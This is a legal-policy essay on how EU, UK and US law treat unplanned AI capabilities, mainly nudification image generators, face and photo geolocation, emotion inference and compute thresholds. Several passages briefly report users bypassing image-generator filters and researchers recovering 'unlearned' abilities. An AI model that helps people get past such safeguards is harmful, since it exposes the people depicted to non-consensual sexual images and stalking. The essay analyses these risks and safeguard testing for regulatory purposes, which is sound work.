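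The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, which sounds stricter than "sufficiently reduce". A recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. But no filter stops everything, so a literal reading would ban nearly every capable image generator. It would also conflict with the recital's statement that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical capability. Courts will probably read "reliably" as allowing only a very low failure rate.

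Providers must also be able to correct misuse they observe or others report. They can correct reported misuse only after release, so the new wording supports a continuing duty more clearly than the older bans do. This matters for Grok and every other image generator already on sale before 2 December 2026.

### One photograph and three suppliers

Suppose a man has a photograph of a colleague, Elena, in her winter coat. He uploads it to three services and tells each one to remove her clothes.

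The ban covers the nudification app because its advertisements promise sexual images of real people, which makes producing them its intended purpose. An authority doesn't have to examine the app's filters. Under Recital 12, systems intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. Making customers tick a box saying the person has consented isn't enough, because it records only the customer's claim. An app that confirmed the identity of the person depicted and obtained that person's explicit consent could be lawful. Adult performers might want such an app for their own pictures.

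The second service is a general image generator that people use for advertisements and birthday cards. Its provider removed sexual pictures from the training data, screens requests and finished pictures, and suspends users who keep trying to make sexual pictures. The service refuses the man's request. If another user later finds a wording that gets through, that alone doesn't put the provider in breach, but if the provider hears about it and does nothing for months, its safeguards may no longer be adequate.

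The third service uses the same model, whose weights the provider had published. Another company downloaded them, built an unfiltered website around them, and advertises it for "unrestricted creativity". The company has never mentioned nudity, so the system's intended purpose may be hard to prove. But an ordinary request undresses Elena every time, and there are no safeguards to prevent it. Because the company supplies the system under its own name, it is the system's provider, and it has very probably breached point (ba).

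Whether the original provider is also responsible depends partly on how hard the filters were to remove. If the provider published a complete program with a filter that anyone could switch off in the settings, that program arguably produced the images without significant modification. If the provider published only the weights, it can argue that Article 5 covers systems and that it supplied a model. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases, but as a way of releasing AI systems, so it doesn't settle whether Article 5 covers weights published alone.

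The two general services can have the same underlying ability, but only one is likely to be illegal, because the Act bans supplying the ability without adequate protection rather than the ability itself.

### How well the safeguards work

Recital 12 lists measures at every stage, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, limiting use, and setting up procedures for reporting abuse. Some of these measures are easier to remove than others.

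Filters are the easiest safeguard to remove when people run a model on their own computers. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, came with a filter for sexual images that users could switch off. Rando and colleagues found that year that the filter was also easy to bypass. Cleaning the training data lasts longer because there is nothing to switch off. Stability AI removed most nudity from the data for version 2.0. Researchers have also tried to erase concepts from trained models, but Pham and colleagues tested several of these methods in 2023 and recovered the supposedly erased concepts in every case.

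People can also train an ability back in. In 2025 Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 publicly available image-model variants made to depict particular people. Many of these variants, though not all, were for sexual images. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. Of the variants whose subjects the researchers could identify, 96% depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

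Services that keep the model on their own computers can do better. Reuters' tests suggest that by early 2026 the main competitors could refuse direct requests that Grok accepted, which is strong evidence that Grok was below the state of the art. That doesn't mean the competitors were safe, since *WIRED* had reported in December 2025 that users were getting Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures.

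A low failure rate can still produce many images. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, a million attempts would produce 10,000 images. If attempts are independent, a user who tries n times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 39% after 50 attempts and 63% after 100. Suspending the account after five attempts would lower the probability to about 5%. Real attempts aren't independent, since users learn from each refusal, so persistent users would probably succeed more often than this. Monitoring accounts can therefore matter as much as improving the filter, and a regulator who measures only the failure rate per request would miss this.

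Providers who publish their weights can't monitor anyone or suspend an account. They have to rely on what they do before release.

### Vague wording, open models and satire

One criticism is that a provider can't tell in advance what is "reasonable and adequate". The Act doesn't set a failure rate or require a particular test, yet violations carry its highest fines. The reply is that a fixed number would soon be out of date, and that companies could tune their systems to pass one test while failing others. Safety law for physical products also relies on general standards. This is a convincing defence of the Act's wording but a less convincing one of its timetable, since the European Commission published its draft guidelines on the same day the ban began to apply.

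Developers of open models can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and they fear being held responsible for what strangers do with it. Recital 12 partly addresses this by judging corrective measures in light of how a system was released. Shultz and colleagues, by contrast, want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models and the gateway sites that lead people to nudification apps. A gateway site that only provides links isn't an AI system, so Article 5 doesn't apply to it.

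Much of this disagreement is about whether adding a ready-made file to an open model is a "significant technical modification". Such files are easy to find, so almost every capable open image model could fail the test if adding one doesn't count as significant. If it does count, the ban doesn't apply to the original model's provider and misses one of the main ways people make these images. Adding a file should probably count as significant for the original provider, who doesn't control the file, but anyone who supplies the model and the file together as a finished system should be responsible for the result.

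The ban also restricts expression. A realistic sexual image of a head of government can be political satire, and point (ba) has no exception for satire or art. In recital 14, the European Union defends the restriction as closely tailored because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows depictions made with consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards. Satirists can still use cartoons. The restriction on realistic images seems justified, since the person depicted suffers much the same harm whatever the satirist intended.

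The greater harm to expression may come from providers who block too much. An image generator usually can't tell whether the person in a photograph consented, or whether a face it is asked to draw belongs to a real person. The easiest way to comply is to refuse all nudity, including life drawing and pictures for breast cancer leaflets. Recital 12 clarifies that the ban doesn't cover medical simulations, virtual fitting rooms or nudes of people who don't exist, but it doesn't require providers to allow them.

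### The first days of the ban

The European Commission announced the draft guidelines on 2 December 2026 in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, and they are open for comments until 8 January 2027. Until the final version appears, recital 12 is the most detailed explanation that has been formally adopted. The 2025 Guidelines on Article 5 predate the amendment.

The Commission's first action was under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach people through their services and what they do to prevent it. The Commission describes app stores as often the main way to reach these apps, and a few large companies are easier to question than hundreds of small operators who may be outside Europe. Article 5 is also poorly suited to action against app stores, because a store that passes on another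 company's app is not normally the one that first places it on the market.

The AI Office will supervise Grok because X is a very large online platform and because companies in the same group develop the model and the product. For systems built into such platforms, the assessment starts from the risk reports and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires, though the AI Office keeps the power to investigate. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system that only the Office supervises, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

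The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, but the limit for nudification apps will often be far below €35 million. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower of the two amounts applies to small and medium-sized companies. An app business with annual sales of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, while a group with sales of €10 billion could be fined €700 million. This makes the fines a much stronger threat to makers of general-purpose systems than to businesses that sell only nudification apps, which may be affected more by removal from app stores and loss of payment services.

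The European Commission says that people in the pictures can enforce the bans directly in court, without waiting for a regulator. They also keep any rights that national law gives them over their image and privacy.

### The British offences

The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying a program "made or adapted" to create child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. In January 2026, during the Grok episode, ministers said they would use the same bill to criminalise supplying tools designed to make intimate images of adults without their consent.

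"Made or adapted" fits a nudification app or a model that someone has retrained for abuse. It doesn't easily fit Grok, which xAI made for many purposes. The EU's test of foreseeable outcomes and missing safeguards fills this gap. The narrower British wording is easier to defend in a criminal law, because a developer shouldn't risk prison if a court later finds a filter inadequate. British law covers possession as well as supply, so police can act against someone who keeps such a tool at home, whom the AI Act might not reach.

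Since 6 February 2026, British law has also made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to request one, whatever tool produces it. Someone who tells Grok to undress a colleague in a photo can therefore commit an offence even if he never shares the result. Once such an image is shared, Shultz and colleagues note, the UK and the United States now require platforms to remove it within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

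Both systems needed an exception for testing. A developer can't show that its safeguards work without trying to defeat them, but a test that defeats the safeguards against child abuse material creates an illegal image. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised technology companies and child protection groups run these tests. Recital 13 of the EU regulation treats testing for compliance as a legitimate activity, but point (bb) exempts it only where national law provides a defence. A company could therefore legally run a test in one member state and risk prosecution for the same test in another. Testing with images of adults is easier, because testers can use photographs of people who have agreed to take part.

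## Rules that attach to the model and what it can do

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act apply to general-purpose models themselves, whatever anyone later builds with them, unlike the Act's bans and high-risk rules. They could therefore be used to regulate unplanned capabilities, but their strictest duties concern large-scale harm from the most advanced models. It is doubtful how far those duties cover naming strangers or working out where photographs were taken.

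### Duties for all models and for the most powerful

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities, and to tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who publish a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply the documentation, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

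A model provider's duty to inform other companies could help with unplanned capabilities. Suppose a company builds a meeting assistant on another firm's model, and the model tends to remark on people's moods without being asked. The company needs to know this, because its customers could breach the ban on inferring emotions at work. Article 53 requires the provider to give such companies documentation that helps them comply with the Act. But the provider can only document the abilities it knows about, and the company may receive no documentation if the model is open.

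*Article 55* of the EU AI Act adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. Under *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers).

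The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is less than half the maximum for a banned practice.

### What training compute leaves out

Training compute, the number of operations used in training, is a stand-in for capability because models trained with more of it generally do better on tests. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) calls this a solid empirical trend, but points out that capability also depends on the quality of the training data, which training compute doesn't measure.

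A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data would need about 1.08 × 10^25, which is just above it. A model's ability to recognise a face or a street does not change in any particular way between those two sizes.

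Small models can have the relevant abilities. Qwen2-VL-7B, the best general-purpose model in Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's face-matching tests, has about 7 billion parameters. Even training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^23 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power when it runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or try several times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one go might take only 10^24 in one that works this way. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but o3's ability to zoom in on a photograph and search the web shows how much can happen after training. Ansari found that neither the AI Act's threshold nor its American and British counterparts count computing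 power used when the model runs.

The threshold can also cover too many models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training compute for leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold that once covered only the leading models soon includes models far behind them. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary, but the Commission still has to rely on the figures that developers report.

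A second threshold determines which models count as general-purpose. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's criteria are at least 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate certain kinds of content, such as text. CLIP does not generate content, so a model like it would probably fall outside these rules, even though it can name celebrities and guess locations. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a similar gap in biology, where the focus on language leaves the status of a powerful protein model unclear.

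The rules for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55 also don't apply to dedicated face recognition networks, because these do only one thing. That is reasonable, since other parts of the Act cover them, but it excludes the tools that match faces best.

### Is naming a face or a street a systemic risk?

Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a code of practice. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted in 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission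 another adequate way of complying.

None of the four covers face identification or geolocation, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list the risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to privacy and data protection, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Signatories then examine the nature and source of each risk. Possible sources include a model's ability to process images and sound, its access to tools, and capabilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights.

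If a provider concludes that a risk is systemic, it must describe how the harm could happen, test the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable and reduce it if it isn't. A provider of a strong vision-language model should therefore at least put face identification and geolocation on its first list. Whether it must go further depends on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

Under that definition, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to things such as fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on the models.

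"Specific" could mean that only the most advanced models pose the risk. Face identification would then not qualify, because small models can match faces and dedicated networks do it better. Geolocation probably wouldn't qualify either, because GPT-4o often gave the same answers as o3, and the two models that did so well in Jiang and colleagues' 2026 tests came from their makers' cheaper lines.

Alternatively, "specific" could mean that the risk comes from advanced capabilities and grows with them, even if weaker models pose it to a lesser degree. Recital 110, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes, supports this wider reading, because its examples of systemic risk include the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content, which much weaker models can produce in quantity. Geolocation fits this reading well, because general models have become more accurate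 with each generation and have overtaken specialised tools in the fairest comparison so far. Face identification fits less well as long as general models remain behind dedicated ones.

The other two conditions depend on scale. A man who uses a chatbot to find out where his former partner lives may do terrible harm, but one such case doesn't affect the EU market. A model that thousands of apps rely on comes much closer to meeting the definition, because it could let advertisers, fraudsters and police forces cheaply work out where millions of public photographs were taken.

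Large-scale geolocation by a widely used model can therefore count as a systemic risk, on the better reading, while recognising faces from memory probably can't yet. But the provider makes the first assessment, and it has a reason to prefer the narrower reading, which means less work. The Code directs signatories to resolve doubts in good faith, considering how likely and how severe the harm is. This at least gives the AI Office grounds to challenge a provider that never considered privacy.

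Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the definition of systemic risk is itself wrong. They see no clear reason why manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause it. In finance, they argue, systemic risk comes from how institutions affect each other rather than from the properties of any one institution. They call Grok's production of sexual images on X a nearly perfect example of a risk that arises from combining a model with a platform. This is a strong objection, since the harm didn't require the best image model, only one that X users could reach by replying to other people's photographs.

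### California and New York

American state laws on advanced models define the relevant harm more narrowly than the EU does. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk".

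SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

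New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also applied to models starting at 10^26 training operations, with a further condition about the cost of training, and set the level of harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It covered harm from the same kinds of weapons and from serious crimes that a model commits with little human involvement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

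If a model helped 10,000 stalkers find 10,000 people, it would be a disaster, but it wouldn't meet California's definition. Each case would be a separate incident with one victim, a person would commit each crime, and loss of privacy is neither an injury nor damage to property. The same goes for an employer that uses a model to sort a million applicants by their politics.

This is because legislators wrote the laws for sudden disasters that existing law could punish only afterwards, and left privacy to other statutes, such as California's rules on precise geolocation. That division would work well if the privacy statutes covered what models can do, but it is debatable whether California's rules cover locations that a model infers from photographs.

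### Four kinds of threshold

Before SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because its focus on large and expensive models could overlook smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He then commissioned a study of how to regulate advanced AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) sort the possible thresholds into four kinds, by whether they measure the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself or its impact. The table applies each kind to the abilities in the earlier cases.

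| What the threshold measures | Example | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | A small company's geolocation service |
| Cost | More than 10^25 training operations | Small models, and extra computing power at the time of use |
| Model | Share of test photographs located within 1 km | Any ability without a test |
| Impact | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU | A tool popular with a few thousand stalkers |

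Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the law. They advise against using training compute alone and suggest that it works best as a first filter that is easy to apply. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. Test results exist only after training, and the number of users is known only after release. A threshold based on the number of users could therefore hardly work for a rule about which photographs to leave out of the training data, because the developer would not know in time whether the rule applied.

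For an ability that threatens privacy, a threshold based on the model itself fits best because it measures what causes concern. But it also needs an agreed test, and geolocation results depend heavily on the choice of pictures. GPT-4.1 did far better on pictures resembling social media posts than on street views, and a legislator could make almost any model pass or fail by choosing which pictures to use.

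The EU can already consider a model's impact, because the Commission may designate one as posing systemic risk based on factors such as its number of users. A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes ways to measure this, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Designation would bring a widely used model with modest capabilities under Article 55, but its provider would have to assess geolocation only if that risk met the definition in Article 3(65).

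### Classifying models by what they can do

Another Joint Research Centre study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), proposes deciding whether a model is general-purpose by testing its capabilities instead of counting operations. It narrows a list of 14 cognitive abilities to four: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

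Each test question gets a score, from zero upwards, for how much of each ability it demands. A model's level in an ability is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions at level 2 in logical reasoning, 55% at level 3 and 30% at level 4. Its success rate falls to 50% about a fifth of the way from level 3 to level 4, so its level is about 3.2. To measure each ability separately, the method ignores questions that demand more of some other ability than of the one being measured. A regulator would then combine the four levels and compare the result with a threshold, which Burden and colleagues leave for policymakers to set.

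This is fairer than an average test score, which depends on how hard the questions are. The method can also predict how a model will do on new questions. Given one question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, the method generally ranks them correctly at least 85% of the time.

But the four chosen abilities are a poor guide to the cases in the earlier sections. The ten that Burden and colleagues set aside include visual processing, navigation, and understanding other people's minds, which are closer to recognising faces, locating photographs and inferring emotions. The tests they recommend consist of 16,108 text questions, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), so they contain no photographs. Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal for identifying the most advanced models has the same limit. It combines scores on tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming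 and compares the result with a reference model's.

Neither study set out to measure threats to privacy, so this isn't a flaw in them, but it shows that a law can be "capability-based" in two different ways. It can depend on how capable a model is overall, as Articles 51 to 55 do, or on whether the model can do one particular thing. Better measurement of overall capability would improve the first kind of law but wouldn't show whether a model can find Marta's holiday cottage.

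### Finding an ability nobody looked for

A law that depends on whether a model has particular abilities works only if someone can find them. According to Recital 111 in the Act's preamble, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after the model is on the market or when deployers start using it.

Chess is a harmless example. In September 2023, users discovered that one of OpenAI's text models, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, played about as well as a decent club player if they gave it the moves in the format of a published game record. OpenAI's chat models played much worse. Nobody appears to have advertised the ability, and an evaluator who tested only the chat models, or described the board in ordinary sentences, could easily have missed it.

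Test results depend on prompts and tools even when evaluators know what they are looking for. GPT-4o gave a checkable location for far more of the DoxBench photographs when Luo and colleagues told it to reason about the clues first. Burden and colleagues advise policymakers to specify which tools, such as web search, a model should have during a test. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed for improving a finished model, such as better prompting and tools, helped as much as multiplying its training compute by more than five. An evaluation therefore gives a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and better prompts or tools can let the same model do more after the test.

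The Code of Practice addresses this problem by requiring evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and to use the tools that the finished product will have. Evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and under the Code at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. These rules are good for testing abilities already on the provider's list, but they help less with abilities that aren't on it.

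Evaluators can partly automate the search for a model's abilities. In 2025 Lu, Hu and Clune had one language model invent tasks, test another model on them and judge the results. This produced thousands of tasks, grouped into dozens of areas of strength and weakness, some of them surprising. A provider could run such a search before every release, but someone would still have to notice that a harmless-looking ability, such as naming the architectural style of a balcony, can help find the person who lives there.

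Reports from users can reveal harms that tests miss. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful incidents, modelled on those for aircraft and vaccines, and argue that it would spare regulators from having to list every possible harm in advance. Such a system would have worked for Grok, because its pictures appeared in public below the originals. It would work much less well for geolocation or emotion recognition, because the people affected seldom find out. Underreporting is already a problem in other fields, even where reporting is compulsory.

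For the abilities covered in the earlier sections, though, ignorance is no longer the main obstacle, because developers have known about all of them for years and can test for them in every new model. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 with vision covered geolocation and reported that the model usually could not narrow a location down further than the city. That reassuring result was out of date by 2025, when o3 placed most of Luo and colleagues' pictures of homes within a mile of their true location.

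Some published tests, including those on naming people in photographs, measure only refusals. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o reported that the model refused 98% of the requests to identify someone by voice that it should have refused. Such figures help in judging a product's safeguards, but they don't show how many voices the model could recognise if a user got past the refusal. Applying a capability-based rule would require that information.

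### Removing an ability, and open weights

If an evaluator finds an unwanted ability, the provider can try to remove it from the trained model using one of several methods known as unlearning, but removal is often incomplete. In 2024 Deeb and Roger tested whether such methods had removed facts from language models or only hidden them, and recovered 88% of the original accuracy. Pham and colleagues also recovered supposedly erased concepts from image models. Regulators should therefore test a provider's claim that it has removed an ability.

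Some abilities are also easier to separate from the rest. A developer could delete names from the captions of photographs of people before training, which would give the model much less information for connecting faces to names. The model could still describe a person's hair or clothes, but it might also still match two photographs that a user supplied, since matching them doesn't require names. Geolocation is harder to separate because a model needs the same knowledge to describe pictures.

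Incomplete removal is more serious when a model's weights are open. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that models people can run and modify on their own computers considerably increase the risks but may still fall below the thresholds for the strictest duties. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer add a filter or suspend accounts, so evaluators should test an open model as if its safeguards were already gone.

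Responsibility also becomes harder to assign once other people modify a model. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider when a modified model should count as a new one. This can be decided by comparing what the two versions can do, or by using a stand-in such as the computing power spent on the change. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use computing power. As a rule of thumb, whoever modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

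Suppose someone retrains an open model with 7 billion parameters to work out where photographs of homes were taken, going three times through 20,000 pictures of 1,000 tokens each. By the usual estimate, this takes about 2.5 × 10^18 operations. If the original training took 6.3 × 10^23 operations, the one-third threshold would be 2.1 × 10^23, more than 80,000 times as much as the retraining used. The person who retrained the model therefore wouldn't take on any of the duties in Articles 53 and 55, however accurate the model had become.

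## Whether the law should target the capability or the use

For each of the five abilities, a general-purpose system meets some of the rule's criteria (function, purpose, input data, setting or responsible actor) but can fall outside the rule because of others.

| Ability | Parts that fit | Parts that fail | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming people from their faces | Function; setting, for live police use in public places | Input data: a model that recalls a face needs no database. Actor: private users are mostly exempt | The GDPR, and perhaps the Illinois consent law |
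| Locating photographs | Function, in American state privacy laws | Input data: a guess from a picture may not be "derived from a device". Actor: individuals are exempt | The GDPR's broad definition of personal data; laws on stalking |
| Inferring emotions, beliefs and sexual orientation | Function; setting, for emotions | Input data: text falls outside both bans, as the Commission reads them. Purpose: the provider of a general assistant rarely has the banned one | The GDPR, especially for beliefs and orientation; the high-risk rules on hiring from December 2027 |
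| Detecting lies | Purpose and setting, because the employer's aim counts | Input data: the federal American law probably misses tools that read only text | Broader state laws, such as the one in Massachusetts |
| Making sexual images of real people | Function; purpose, which a foreseeable outcome can replace | Actor: some private users, and perhaps developers who publish only a model's weights | National criminal law; the Digital Services Act |

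In four of the five rows, the system falls outside the rule because the rule requires a particular input, such as biometric data, a device's signal or a database of faces. A legislator could widen that input whether the rule targets what a system can do or what people do with it, which is the choice most debate about AI regulation focuses on. The two approaches differ in who has to act and whether they have to act before anyone does harm.

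### The case for regulating use

A reporter verifying a photograph of a bombed building and a stalker studying a photograph of someone's balcony can both ask a model where the picture was taken. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) illustrate this problem with phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like an ordinary deadline reminder. Only the linked page is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to it, so a developer could not prevent the model from writing phishing emails without preventing it from writing emails altogether.

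Harm also depends on the setting. An autistic person may use an assistant to learn what a friend's expression means, and an employer may use the same assistant to judge job applicants by their expressions. A rule that removed the assistant's ability to read expressions would protect the applicants, but it would also take away the autistic person's help.

In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* that the Act's high-risk duties should follow actual high-risk uses. The member states' draft would have applied those duties to general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk ways. People can use almost any such system that way, so its provider would have had to manage the risks of every imaginable use. The paper also supported some minimum duties for all developers, for example on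 transparency and discriminatory training data.

California's governor made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, the bill on large AI models. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objects that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Newsom wrote that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. But his other main objection, that smaller models might be just as dangerous, supports using a better measure of capability than size, rather than regulating use.

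The case for regulating use is strongest for abilities with many good uses, such as geolocation. It is weaker where the output is harmful regardless of how it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and think developers should train models to refuse requests for it. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting.

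Grok is a good test of this disagreement. Its competitors' refusals show that protection built into a product can work. But testing the image model alone could not have revealed the danger of public replies on X. Cullen's position fits these facts better than a rule of always examining the model or never examining it.

Use-based rules can also burden far more people than rules for developers do. Until March 2025, Texas legislators considered HB 1709, a bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the bill defined a decision so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment because a social network's algorithm chose who saw its job advertisement. The company would also have had to answer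 technical questions about a system it hadn't built.

Some companies may conclude that a rule doesn't apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing experience in New York, that a policy can fail if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. An employer that asks a chatbot about Nora's temperament makes that decision alone, because nobody outside the firm sees the question.

### The case for regulating capability

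A provider can act before anyone is harmed, and there are far fewer providers than users. Suppose a service has 500 million users and one in 10,000 uses it to find or expose someone. Authorities would have to investigate 50,000 people spread across many countries, but they would have only one provider to deal with. Few of the people affected would know to complain.

The AI Act's exclusion for personal use strengthens this argument, because if the provider has no duty either, nobody has one under the Act.

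In the policy brief *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (April 2023), researchers from the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and other organisations argued for regulating developers. The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act effectively exempted the developers of general-purpose models from several requirements, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. The brief called for regulation throughout a product's life, "not just at the application layer" (quoted in Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI*, 2023). The people who choose the training data and the design make decisions that a customer can't undo.

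The final Act does regulate the developers of general-purpose models, but the Commission's guidance comes close to letting them avoid liability with a standard legal disclaimer, which the researchers also warned against, according to NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*. The guidance accepts terms of use as a provider's main safeguard against emotion inference at work, and it lets providers avoid the high-risk category by consistently excluding high-risk uses.

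The best reply to the argument about numbers is that a provider can act early but not precisely. It doesn't know the reason for a request, so it must often block both the reporter and the stalker or let both through. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the provider can't block requests to that copy.

The argument about private users is weak because legislators chose to exempt them and could narrow the exemption. The British offence of creating an intimate image without consent is a use-based rule that already covers what people do at home. A similar rule on geolocation would be harder to enforce, because a fake nude is often discovered when someone shares it, while a man who has learned his former partner's address from a chatbot never needs to show anyone the answer.

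Capability-based rules can also discourage developers from finding out what their models do. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one brings them under stricter regulation. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a developer that tests its own model and finds a misuse it can't prevent has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway.

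The EU's ban on sexual images largely avoids this problem because it depends on what was reasonably foreseeable, not on what the provider found, so a company gains nothing by not testing its image editor on photographs of real people. The same approach would work for the other four abilities, which developers have known about for years.

### A trigger that ignores the input

In August 2026 Shinnosuke Horiuchi of Rikkyo University in Tokyo proposed a rule that combines elements of both approaches. It would treat an inference about someone's mind in the same way whether it came from a face, an essay or a brain scan. As Horiuchi sets it out in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, the rule would apply under three conditions:

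- Software produces or materially shapes a score, label or other result, or someone has configured it to do so.
- Someone presents or treats the result as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, intends or is psychologically disposed.
- The result relates to an identifiable person.

The inference doesn't have to be accurate for the rule to apply, and calling it an "engagement score" wouldn't exempt it. But "general technical capability is insufficient", so the rule wouldn't cover an assistant merely because it could judge someone's mood.

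Duties would build up over three stages. Anyone setting up a system to make such inferences would have to tell people about it and collect no more data than necessary. Once the system produced an inference about Nora, she would be entitled to see and correct it, and there would be limits on keeping it or passing it on. Using the inference to reject her would add duties about the decision itself. Meeting the later duties wouldn't excuse a breach of the earlier ones, so Nora's consent to the use of a score wouldn't justify collecting the data in secret.

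The duties would vary in strictness depending on the answers to seven questions about matters such as secrecy, the person's freedom to refuse and the decision at stake. These answers would place each practice in one of three tiers or under a presumptive ban.

| Level | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | No higher level applies, as with an app that tracks its user's own mood on a phone | Explain the inference and its limits; allow deletion; don't share by default |
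| Tier 2 | Invasive or continuous monitoring, disclosure of a sensitive trait to others, or vulnerability due to age, health or dependence | Show that the inference is valid for its purpose; test it on different groups; obtain renewable permission |
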